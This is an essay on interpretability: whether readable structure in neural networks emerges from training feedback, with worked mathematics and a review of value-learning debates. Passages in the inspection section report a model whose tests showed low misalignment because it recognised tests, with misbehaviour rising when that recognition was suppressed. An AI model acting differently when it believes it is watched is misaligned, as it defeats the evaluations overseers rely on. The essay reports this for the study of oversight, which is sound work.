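# Can readable internal structure emerge from learned feedback, or must human concepts be built in?

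## What the question asks and why it matters

A neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. Its developers choose a general form with a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a procedure that adjusts those numbers in response to examples or people's reactions. Neural networks now write software, predict how proteins fold and prove theorems. Their developers can say exactly how the training works, but they usually cannot say how a finished network arrives at a given answer. The field that tries to explain this is called interpretability, and its mechanistic branch relies on experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes researchers who propose variables inside the network, derive predictions from them and intervene on the network to test those predictions.

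Researchers disagree about how a neural network could come to have internal structure that people can read. Some expect training to produce it unaided, so that people only need the right way to look for it. Others doubt that people can read anything in a network that doesn't already match human ideas, and some of them would have designers build in a fixed framework of human concepts before or during training. The answer affects how much of an AI system anyone could check and how much a checkable system would cost to build.

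### From photograph to answer

Suppose a small network sorts photographs of animals into cats, dogs, elephants and fish. Its input is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer has its own set of weights, one per pixel. The unit multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The whole layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of pixel values, W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h is called the layer's activity, or activation. The next layer does the same with h as its input, and the last layer produces four scores, one per animal. The network's answer is the animal with the highest score.

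Before training, the weights and the answers are random. The training procedure presents a photograph with its correct label and computes an error L, which is large when the correct animal got a low score. It then uses calculus to find, for each weight w, the rate ∂L/∂w at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. If the rate is 0.5 and η is 0.1, a weight of 0.40 drops to 0.35. The procedure updates all the weights at once, then repeats the process with the next photograph. After enough photographs, most of the answers are right.

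The label "elephant" contains no information about trunks or ears, or about which unit should respond to them. Both this label and a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply are unstructured feedback, meaning training signals that do not specify how the system should organise its internals. Two units in the same layer could swap all their incoming and outgoing weights without changing any of the network's answers, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between the two arrangements. Symmetry breaking concerns how a network might settle on one anyway.

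This is why nobody writes the internals by hand. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats the researcher Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the developer's choices to water, sunlight and a trellis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers, unlike botanists, can read every weight exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still can't explain what the whole system is doing. Training can also produce odd rules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes image networks that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide and a fish by human fingers, presumably because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. No programmer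 would have written the rule about fingers, but training rewarded it because it helped the network match the labels.

### Representations and features

A representation is a pattern of internal activity that encodes something about a trained system's input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for representations from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, if some activity in the animal network represents "has a trunk", we should be able to tell from that activity whether the photograph contains a trunk. Second, erasing that information should make the network worse at its task. Third, copying the activity from an elephant photograph into the processing of a cat photograph should predictably make the network treat the cat as an animal with a trunk. The third test rules out activity that merely accompanies trunks, because a representation of a trunk must also be able to represent one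 that isn't there.

A feature is one property that a network encodes, often as a direction in the space of its activations. In a layer of two units whose activity can be negative or positive, each photograph corresponds to a point on a plane. "Furry" might correspond to the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "scaly" to (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at right angles, since 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so anyone who knew them could measure fur without picking up scales. Yet each unit on its own responds to both properties. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that rotation alone can give single units several meanings (the field calls such units polysemantic) even when the features do not overlap. A person who inspects a network unit by unit may therefore think its features are mixed together when they are separate.

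Superposition is a more stubborn kind of muddle, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with the others, and reading along one direction also picks up part of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable because most features are absent from most photographs. In the extreme case, a single unit carries two features, "trunk" and "fins", and its activity equals trunk minus fins. An elephant gives +1 and a fish gives −1. Applying ReLU to the activity recovers the trunk, and applying it to the negative of the activity recovers the fins. This fails only when a photograph shows both an elephant and a fish, because the two features cancel. Shi and colleagues report that as two such features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in each, while the best linear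 readout accounts for only half. So one method can read a feature that another largely misses. The gap persists in larger layers. A single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number active at once, while methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a width only roughly proportional to that number.

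Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to undo the overlap. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces their use on language models to Anthropic's experiments with superposition in toy networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that turns the first network's activity h into a much longer list a, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds h as a sum of fixed directions weighted by the entries of a. It is trained to keep the rebuilt activity close to the original and the list sparse, typically by minimising ‖h − Da‖² + λ·Σ|aᵢ|, where the columns of D are the directions and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. For the animal network, 500 units might become a dictionary of 8,000 entries, with about twenty active on any photograph. A person then looks at the photographs that activate an entry most and tries to name what they share.

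The method has found many features in large models. Amodei reports more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial language model, including one for music that expresses discontent, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that this feature influenced its behaviour. Good labels alone are weaker evidence, because people may be able to describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it, as Shi and colleagues warn. They cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The features found also depend on the dictionary's size. Sharkey and colleagues discuss features that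 split as the dictionary grows, so that one entry for cats is replaced by separate entries for breeds, and it is then unclear which list describes the network's own parts.

### Three claims that come apart

"The network has readable structure" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Readable internal structure can mean that distinct parts form inside the system, which is a claim about the network alone. It can also mean that a person can work out what the parts do, well enough to predict when a part will be active and what will happen if someone changes it. That also depends on the person's patience and tools. Or it can mean that the parts match concepts the person already had, where a concept is a category or idea that a person can name, recognise in new cases and reason with.

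A part of the animal network that responds to trunks would satisfy all three. But the network might also contain a part that responds to a faint ripple in the pixel values, which is invisible to the eye and tends to occur in pictures of fish. That part could be distinct even if nobody could describe it from the photographs. Another part might track the ratio of ear spacing to muzzle length, which helps tell cats from small dogs. Nobody has a word for this ratio, but someone who studied enough examples could learn to predict the part's activity and might even find the ratio useful. A concept can also be familiar without having a distinct part. For example, a classifier may be able to detect "indoors" from activity spread across the whole layer, even though the network doesn't use that information.

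The field's methods depend on different claims. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do and validating the descriptions. Decomposition requires distinct parts and description requires parts that people can understand, but neither requires concepts that people already have. Sharkey and colleagues contrast reverse engineering with starting from a concept and searching the network for it. Such a search is easier to score, but it can find only what researchers thought to look for.

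Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the set of concepts a machine has from the set humans have. Some of the machine's concepts lie outside the human set, and people could learn some of these with effort and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call any others alien concepts, which matter to the network's computation but which no explanation could convey. Their principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, or, in a weaker form, most of it. They acknowledge that they offer no argument for its truth. Even the strong form would not settle whether people already have the needed concepts or how much work learning them would take.

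### What inspection is for

A system is inspectable if a person can examine it and then correctly predict or change what it does. How much they must understand depends on what they want to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that guaranteeing a model's behaviour requires a more precise explanation than monitoring or steering it does, and they quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's view that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

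Auditors search for faults before they do harm. An auditor who already suspects that the animal network identifies fish by fingers only needs to examine one feature and test whether the answer changes without it. Without a specific suspicion, the auditor needs tools that reveal unexpected faults. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, made from two copies of a language model. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes represented a situation as a test without stating this in its output. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the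 researchers checked these findings by independent methods. Such tools can help find faults, but to certify that a network has no serious fault, an auditor would have to understand nearly everything in it that affects behaviour, because the unread part could contain one.

Predicting behaviour in new situations also requires a lot of knowledge. Someone who knows that the network classifies animals by hide can predict, without running the test, that it will classify a cat-shaped figure covered in elephant skin as an elephant. They must know how much weight the network gives hide relative to shape, not only that a hide feature exists. A new situation may also activate features that were never active while anyone was watching.

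Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that partial understanding of a model can be enough to correct a fault in it. It uses the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% in Anthropic's tests, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method, did no better. The DeepMind team still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. A correction must also avoid collateral damage. If "fingers" overlaps with "monkey" in superposition, removing "fingers" will disturb "monkey", and the person making the change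 may not know to check.

The practical need to inspect networks has been growing. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Yet he also reports that Anthropic's interpretability team is moving away from its old aim of decomposing networks completely and towards monitoring, investigating misbehaviour and anticipating what training will do. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, calling near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach. This leaves no adequate method for the most demanding tasks, certifying the absence of faults and predicting behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. These tasks would be much easier if training produced networks already divided into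 parts that people could read, or if designers could build such parts in.

### Three views

One view is that feedback is enough, because training a system with mildly non-linear responses will produce distinct parts that people can inspect, even though nobody designed them. A second view is that regularities in the world (natural latents, in one technical version) lead people and machines to many of the same concepts. A third is that people can read learned structure only where it matches concepts they already have. Some who hold this view conclude that designers should build in a skeleton of human concepts, meaning a set of concepts, sometimes with the relations between them, that is fixed inside the system before or during training.

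## The view that structure can be learned from feedback without being designed

The case for letting training determine a system's internal structure developed in debates about value learning, the problem of getting an AI system to learn what people want when nobody can write it down in full. A handful of researchers held these debates between 2019 and 2021 on two linked online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They mostly asked how a system could come to have the right values, and only occasionally whether anyone could read the resulting structure. The debates bear on both questions because a designer who specifies the steps by which a system reasons about values also decides what many of its parts will be.

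### A designed procedure and the bitter lesson

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda lays out many such steps. It starts from partial preferences, simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. A smoker offered a cigarette pictures the next ten minutes and ranks smoking above not smoking. The same smoker may also wish not to want cigarettes. This wish is a meta-preference, a preference about preferences, and there can be further levels above it. Armstrong's procedure sorts the partial preferences by level and combines them from the top down, revising the method of combination after each level. The result is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible history of the world a number, higher for better histories.

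The page for the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* describes an approach in which the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions, the preference-learning method and the synthesis process. Armstrong built in this much partly because two people can behave identically and want different things, so the system needs to be told which internal models count as preferences. People also work out what others are thinking by instinct and can't explain how they do it. Armstrong inferred that an AI would have this skill only if designers deliberately built it in.

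Charlie Steiner, who shared Armstrong's aim, replied that July with *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*. He liked the outline better than most, but mainly saw "human-designed features and human-understandable internal moving parts" in it. He thought large models and plenty of computing power might solve some of the problems Armstrong was solving by hand, and compared this opinion to the bitter lesson.

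The computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten the alternatives by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Within a single project, the available computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge looks like one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available. Sutton also argued that because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", designers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods by which a system can find such things for itself.

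Steiner's example was image recognition, where researchers spent years on hand-made features and formal reasoning before much bigger models with almost no designed features finally worked. He added what he admitted was a just-so story about residual networks, in which each layer makes a modest change to its input. Early researchers had pictured each unit as taking one logical step, about the size a person might take, and had tuned the units accordingly. In this story, progress came when they pictured the network as gradually reshaping the whole space of inputs until the categories were easy to separate.

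This evidence is about performance. It supports the claim that structure can be learned, but by Steiner's own account the winning image recognisers also had far fewer parts that people could understand. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* concludes that the fastest route to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. Steiner wrote only that the algorithm a big model learns "may or may not have your logical steps as emergent features". One commenter asked whether the resulting model of a person's preferences would be inscrutable, and pointed out that people tend to reject values they feel others have imposed on them.

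Steiner's stronger argument was that designed parts may be the wrong parts. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner remarks that preferences are patterns we use to predict and talk about people, not code written in the brain. If so, a designer who builds one compartment for a smoker's craving and another for the wish to quit may be giving the machine a division that the smoker's brain lacks. The machine would then be easy to read but would misdescribe the smoker.

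### What prediction leaves open

In the same post, Steiner argued at length that prediction alone would not produce human concepts. Human values, Steiner wrote, appear only in a narrow band of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. A system scored only on prediction, with unlimited resources, will drift towards a finer description because it predicts better. Steiner considered training a system on both sensory data and text from people, so that words might call up the right concepts inside it, but concluded that this fails in the limit. Once the system encodes the world differently from us, it will also apply what it has learned to new cases differently.

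A commenter objected that a system that understood the level below our values could surely express our values in terms of that level. People's brains also encode things differently, yet a traveller can learn what foreigners care about. Steiner answered with the example of health. Today, the goal "keep me healthy" and a detailed description of well-functioning organs would lead to much the same actions. With better technology they might lead to different ones, since someone who wanted to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wanted to keep their organs would not.

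Steiner's pessimism looks too strong as a forecast about practice. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, but they contain many features that people can name. However, Steiner's argument was about what happens as resources become unlimited, and Steiner left open that some way of "cheating" might work before that point.

The commenter argued that every capable AI will have to generalise well, so better machine learning might also solve the problem of values. Steiner replied that "generalise well" covers several tasks. Suppose a network learns to turn handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary. Converting 33 correctly is harder than handling new handwriting of the same numbers, because 33 has six binary digits and nothing up to 20 needs more than five. The training examples don't determine what the network should do with the sixth digit. Even dropout, which switches off random units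 during training, helps only because it favours smooth boundaries between categories and real categories tend to have them, which is knowledge that people have put into the training method.

Steiner favoured learning but still conceded a large role to design. Designers would stop specifying the internal parts, but they would still have to work hard on whatever makes training pick one generalisation over another. Animal brains may have a similar division. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which controls what the first learns from and when. On this account, evolution built both, so what a system learns can be undesigned even when the feedback it learns from is heavily designed.

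### Feedback on the reasoning itself

In November 2020, Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he wanted a theory of "learning normativity", where normativity is what people mean by "should". His main example was language. Children hear many mistakes and learn not to copy them. Native speakers recognise correct sentences more reliably than they produce them, and can state only some of the rules of grammar. Almost everyone learns correct usage, even though no rule book, collection of texts or panel of speakers fully defines it.

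Demski drew several requirements from this. The system must learn even though any approval or correction could be mistaken, and it should be able to revise its view of what an earlier correction meant. It must also do without a perfect loss function, the formula that scores its errors. Designers who distrust their formula can have the system learn a better one, but then they have to trust the rule for learning it, and the same problem recurs at each higher level. Demski proposed learning at all levels at once. People can comment on only a few levels, so lessons have to carry over from one to another, as a preference for simple explanations does.

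The requirement that matters most for internal structure is process-level feedback, which is feedback on how a system reasons as well as on what it outputs. For example, the animal network recognised fish by the fingers holding them. With ordinary labels, its developers would have to collect photographs of fish without hands and hope that the network dropped the rule. With process-level feedback, they could mark the inference from fingers to fish as bad. Demski had graver cases in mind, such as a system that people reward by pressing a button. The model that best predicts reward is then one in which reward is the button press itself. Further rewards will never count against that model, since it predicts all of them. With process-level feedback, a person could still object to it as a way of thinking about what the reward was for.

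Making such objections generalise is awkward. In Bayesian learning, a system holds a set of hypotheses with probabilities that add up to one, and a person can object to a hypothesis by striking it out. Suppose two closely related bad hypotheses have probability 0.2 each and an unrelated good one has 0.6. Striking out one of the bad hypotheses leaves a total of 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 to restore the sum to one gives the good hypothesis 0.75 and the remaining bad one 0.25. The remaining bad hypothesis becomes more probable even though it is closely related to the rejected one, so a person would have to find and strike out every bad hypothesis separately.

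Demski asked for feedback on the whole process, including the part that handles feedback. Adding a second learner to study which hypotheses people reject and extend the pattern would not be enough, because nobody would be correcting that learner, and it could be just as bad as the first.

Demski's first attempt at a design used quantilizers. A quantilizer draws options from a distribution that people believe seldom contains disasters, ranks them by some measure of value, and picks at random from the top slice. In his design, each round chose the measure of value, the distribution and the size of the slice for the next round, until further rounds changed nothing. But the risk compounds. If one option in a million is a disaster, choosing from the top 1% can raise the chance to one in ten thousand. A second round with the same slice size could raise it to one in a hundred, and after a third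 nothing is guaranteed. This was one of his reasons for suspecting that quantilizers were the wrong place to start, though he hoped that improving judgement from round to round might offset the risk.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the proposal for a newsletter, doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels, because they often miss in the abstract what they would notice in a concrete case. Demski answered that the system must be able to use feedback at any level, but people need not supply it at every level. That answer relies on feedback carrying over between levels, which his theory was supposed to explain.

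### Starting from a model of communication

John Wentworth suggested to Demski that the system start instead with a prior, or initial assumption, that someone is trying to communicate with it. His *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) works through a small game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and can send Bob one of three messages. Bob first takes each message literally. He then reasons that Alice would pick the message that made him most confident of the right object, and discards any reading under which she would have sent a different one.

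| Alice's message | Bob's literal reading | After reasoning about Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | circle | circle |
| "My object is red" | triangle ½, circle ½ | triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | ⅓ for each object | square |

"Red" comes to mean the triangle because Alice would have said "round" if she had the circle. Repeating the reasoning doesn't change this interpretation, so the reasoning has settled. Wentworth wanted an AI to interpret people's instructions this way, and even its own source code, by asking what the programmers must have meant. If the code and the model of the programmers started close enough to the truth, the AI could correct the remaining errors. He called the range of good-enough starting points a basin of convergence, but said the idea solved almost none of the core problems of alignment.

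Demski agreed that his own design had no notion of people trying to communicate. But real people aren't ideal players like Alice, so Wentworth's system would need a rough model of how humans choose their words. Demski objected that starting with such a model would hard-code one view of communication that the system could never get beyond. He preferred to work out how a system could learn at every level, then teach it about communication. He thought letting the system reinterpret its own code might solve the problem, but it looked very difficult. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism. He said his strategy depended heavily on the AI outgrowing its first model of communication, and that there was essentially no theory to show that it could.

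A built-in model of communication can be wrong, even though it builds in less structure than Armstrong's proposal. A commenter on *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* mentioned research in which systems that took people literally proved more robust than systems that assumed people were teaching cleverly, presumably because the second assumption rules out things that people sometimes mean. But Wentworth pointed out in the same discussion that a system that may override everything has no fixed assumptions to fall back on when it starts in the wrong place. Demski's alternative also requires some design, because his quantilizers fix the roles of value function, safe distribution and slice size in advance, although they leave the contents of those roles to learning.

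### Who can see the reasoning

Demski had said that feedback on the whole process was technically hard because the easy solution, a separate overseer, leaves the overseer unsupervised. Steven Byrnes had expected the reason to be that people can't see the process. In human thinking, at least, thoughts about things, thoughts about those thoughts and thoughts about every level at once are mixed together in the same format inside a learned black box, so a designer can't just attach a feedback channel to a particular level.

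Demski replied that transparency was a challenge, but that he was trying to design the system one would want given magically good transparency tools. He also denied that feedback at many levels requires neatly separate levels. If someone has an insight about how to handle uncertainty over values, he argued, the system only has to be able to take it in. Feedback on a whole chain of computation, if anything, conflicts with sorting the chain into levels.

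Demski seems right about the sorting. A teacher can tell a pupil "you assumed what you were trying to prove" without knowing where in the pupil's head the assumption sits, and a system could conceivably learn from such remarks. He concedes Byrnes's point about inspection. The teacher can spot the error because she has seen the proof, but somebody who wants to correct the fingers rule must first find out that the network uses it. The reward-button case is worse, because the bad model and the good one may behave identically until the system gets access to the button. Demski had already acknowledged in his original proposal that people can't expect to understand every model well enough to give feedback on it.

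Process-level feedback can't, by itself, explain how a network becomes readable, because it needs some readability to begin with. It might still make a partly readable network more readable. People could correct the reasoning they can see, favour clearer reasoning, and use an earlier version of the model to help them judge the next. In *Intentional Design*, a recent plan to use feedback in ordinary language to guide what models learn, the interpretability company Goodfire expects most of the early benefit to come after the main phase of training. By then most of a model's representations and internal structure already exist, so the feedback would shape structure it did not create.

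### Fixed points and small corrections

Steiner, commenting on Demski's proposal, distinguished two ways of handling an endless series of preferences about preferences. One is to look for a fixed point, a model of a person that would approve of itself as the right model. The other is to start with a crude model and add a few corrections, each smaller than the last, as physicists do in perturbation theory.

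The equation x = 1 + 0.1x² shows the difference, where 1 is the crude model and the squared term is the correction. Substituting x = 1 into the right-hand side gives 1.1, and repeating the step gives 1.121 and then about 1.126. These values approach a solution near 1.127, and two or three corrections nearly reach it. But the equation has a second solution near 8.873, which is equally self-consistent but far from the starting point. Anyone who asks only for a fixed point may end up there. Demski shared this worry and wrote that consistency was worth having only if it came from sufficiently human-like deliberation, though he still wanted to use fixed points within the design.

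This works only if the corrections are small. With 0.3 in place of 0.1, the equation has no real solution and the values grow without limit. Steiner hoped that preferences would behave well, based on a comparison with conversation. When a driver flashes their headlights to get another driver to check theirs, each models what the other will infer. A few layers of this modelling are enough, and the innermost can be very simple. Steiner was unsure that the comparison would hold, because each level of preference seems to contain the one below it, and the recursion might grow out of control.

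The two approaches also suggest different internal structures. In the fixed-point picture, a single mind answers the questions at every level. Steiner thought corrections could instead be different parts of a mixed model of values. Asking a trained system for "what humans want" might activate one representation, and asking for what humans would want if they knew more might activate another. Steiner expected the system to handle the second request by finding whatever pattern best fitted the phrase, which might match no human concept, rather than by simulating any self-improvement. The difference between the two requests does not explain why training would give each its own part of the model. One candidate explanation is that a small non-linear correction, of the same mathematical kind as the squared term above, can break the symmetry between equivalent arrangements.

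## How weakly non-linear feedback can produce distinct parts

Symmetry is easiest to see in a linear network. With two layers, such a network computes y = W₂W₁x. The first layer turns the input x into the hidden activity h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output y. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x. This equals the old output for every input because Q⁻¹ undoes Q.

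Suppose the input is two numbers, the amount of trunk and the amount of fin in a photograph. In the original network, the first hidden unit holds the amount of trunk and the second holds the amount of fin. Now let Q be a rotation, so that a pure trunk gives the hidden activity (0.6, −0.8) and a pure fin gives (0.8, 0.6). The new second layer reverses the rotation, so the outputs are the same as before. Only the first network is easy to read unit by unit, but feedback on the outputs doesn't favor it, so the hidden units of a linear network have no meaning on their own.

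### What an activation function changes

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which of these changes are still possible when an activation function acts on each hidden unit separately. Any invertible Q works without an activation function, but ReLU allows only reordering the units and multiplying a unit's activity by a positive number, which the next layer can undo by dividing by the same number.

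Other changes can alter the network's output, as the rotated network shows. A pure trunk gives (0.6, −0.8), which ReLU turns into (0.6, 0). The second layer then outputs 0.36 for trunk and 0.48 for fins, so the network classifies an elephant as a fish. A different second layer could not fix this for all inputs. Suppose a unit in the new network received z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the inputs to the two original units. The next layer could compensate only if ReLU(z₁ + z₂) always equalled α·ReLU(z₁) + β·ReLU(z₂) for some fixed α and β. The inputs (1, −1) require α = 0 and the inputs (−1, 1) require β = 0, but the inputs (1, 1) require α + β = 2. Other mixtures fail in a similar way.

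Godfrey and colleagues checked the result on a small image classifier. They applied a random change to one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The classifier lost much less accuracy from a reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation.

Choosing ReLU is explicit symmetry breaking, because the design itself removes a symmetry. This gives the network a privileged basis, a set of directions in activation space that the architecture makes special. The term "privileged basis" comes from interpretability research. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Toy Models of Superposition* with much the same argument about a matrix and its inverse. They say an activation function "breaks the symmetry" and may encourage features to line up with single units. In a language model, the layers that apply an activation function to each unit have a privileged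 basis, but the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, does not.

Elhage and colleagues warn that features often fail to line up with units, even in a privileged basis. One reason is superposition. In one of their experiments, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

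The pentagon also shows that features can be distinct without a privileged basis. The ReLU in this network acts on the five recovered values, so rotating the two-dimensional hidden layer and its readout together doesn't change the output. Training determined the pentagon's shape but did not favor any particular orientation. The five features are distinct directions, but an observer would have to search for them, since the axes of the two hidden units don't indicate where they are.

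Many parts of a language model have this kind of freedom. Attention, for example, multiplies two learned matrices to compute how much one word should draw on another. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that any invertible matrix can be inserted between these two, along with its inverse, without changing the result. Activation functions therefore break the symmetry explicitly only in some layers, where they pick out particular directions, and leave others as free as the linear network.

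Even a ReLU layer can be changed in more ways than reordering and rescaling without affecting the network's output, if it has more units than it needs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue these changes in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. A trunk unit with an outgoing weight of 1 can become two identical units with outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A group of new units can also respond to something quite different, with effects that cancel out before reaching the output. Each ReLU unit has a boundary between the inputs that switch it on and those that don't, and every change in the catalogue preserves at least one unit for each boundary that the network's function depends on. But a person inspecting the layer could still find a clear, nameable unit that has no effect on the answer. Theiss and colleagues also give conditions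 under which choosing the version with the smallest weights removes this freedom, so that each feature's prominence reflects its contribution to the output.

### How an even balance becomes unstable

ReLU leaves open which unit will respond to trunks, since any two units can swap all their weights. If training picks one although nothing in the rules favours either, the symmetry breaking is spontaneous. Feedback here has its engineering sense, in which the strength of a unit's response affects how fast that response grows. The training signal produces this effect because the error depends on how the units already respond.

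The simplest equation with this behaviour is dx/dt = mx − x³. Let x be the difference between two units' responses to trunks, so that x = 0 means they respond equally. Swapping the units turns x into −x but leaves the form of the equation unchanged, so the equation is the same for both units. The number m measures the net push away from equality. It is positive if a small difference between the units reduces the error enough to outweigh whatever pulls their responses together.

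Let m be 0.04. When x is 0.02, the linear term is 0.0008 and the cubic term is 0.000008, a correction of one per cent, which is why the feedback is called weakly non-linear. With the cubic term negligible, x grows at a rate proportional to its size. As x grows, the cubic term catches up. At x = 0.1 the growth rate is 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003, and at x = 0.2 it is 0.008 − 0.008 = 0. Beyond 0.2 the cubic term is larger, so x falls back towards 0.2. A small difference therefore settles at 0.2 if it starts above zero and at −0.2 if it starts below.

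In general, the resting points other than zero satisfy mx = x³, so x = ±√m. They exist only if m is positive. If m is negative, any difference shrinks to zero and the units stay alike. As m rises through zero, the single stable state splits into two, which mathematicians call a pitchfork bifurcation because of the shape of its graph.

The linear term makes a difference grow. Without the cubic term, the difference would grow forever and the system would never settle into either of two definite states. If x starts at exactly zero, it stays there, however large m is. Similarly, two units with identical weights receive identical updates and remain copies of each other, which is why developers start training from random weights.

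### Two units and one feature

A single equation for the difference assumes that the units will separate if m is positive. A fuller model follows both units and shows that they may not. Let a and b be the strengths with which two units carry the same feature, and let them change according to

da/dt = a(m − a² − g·b²)
db/dt = b(m − b² − g·a²).

Each strength grows at rate m while both are small. The growth of a slows as a increases and also as b increases, with g setting how strongly b slows it. Swapping a and b leaves the equations unchanged. If m = 1 and the first unit starts with a slight lead, the outcome depends only on g.

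| Time | g = 2 | g = 1 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.11, 0.10) | (0.11, 0.10) | (0.11, 0.10) |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.43) | (0.55, 0.50) | (0.59, 0.54) |
| 4 | (0.70, 0.45) | (0.73, 0.67) | (0.82, 0.80) |
| 6 | (0.90, 0.21) | (0.74, 0.67) | (0.82, 0.81) |
| 8 | (0.99, 0.04) | (0.74, 0.67) | (0.82, 0.82) |

With g = 2, both units grow at first, at nearly the same rate. Around time 3, the first unit becomes strong enough to make the second start shrinking. The state ends at (1, 0), with the first unit carrying the whole feature. If the second unit had started with the lead, the state would have ended at (0, 1). With g = 0.5, the early lead disappears and the units share the feature equally. With g = 1, the units keep their starting ratio of 1.1 to 1.

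The reason is easiest to see in the ratio of the two strengths. Dividing the first equation by a, dividing the second by b and subtracting gives

d/dt ln(a/b) = (g − 1)(a² − b²).

If a is larger than b, a² − b² is positive. The ratio then grows if g is above 1, shrinks if g is below 1 and stays constant if g equals 1.

The stability of the shared state gives the same condition, and a speed as well. When both units have the same strength s, growth stops at m = s² + g·s², so s² = m/(1 + g). Now push the units slightly apart, to a = s + d and b = s − d. For small d, ln(a/b) is about 2d/s, and a² − b² is 4sd. Substituting these into the equation for the ratio gives

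dd/dt = 2m·(g − 1)/(g + 1)·d.

The gap grows when g is above 1, so the shared state is unstable. For m = 1, the gap grows at a rate of 2/3 when g = 2 but only about 0.02 when g = 1.02, so a system with a slight preference for separation may look shared for a long time. The state in which one unit has everything is stable when g is above 1, because if a² = m and b is tiny, db/dt is about m(1 − g)b, which is negative.

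When g equals 1, both equations multiply their strength by the same number, m − (a² + b²). Rotation doesn't change a² + b², the squared distance from the origin, so the rule has the same rotation symmetry as the linear network. Every point on the circle a² + b² = m is a resting point, and training stops at the one that keeps the starting ratio of a to b.

A linear network gives g = 1. Suppose the network has two hidden units and is trained to multiply its input by m, and each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equal, with value a for one unit and b for the other. The network multiplies its input by a² + b², so for an input of size 1 the squared error is ½(m − a² − b²)². Gradient descent on either of the first unit's weights gives da/dt = a(m − a² − b²), which is the equation above with g = 1. Although the network is linear, it learns non-linearly because the weights of the two layers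 multiply each other. The learning equation contains the cubic term that stops growth, but no unit ends up with a feature of its own, so non-linearity alone is not enough to produce distinct parts.

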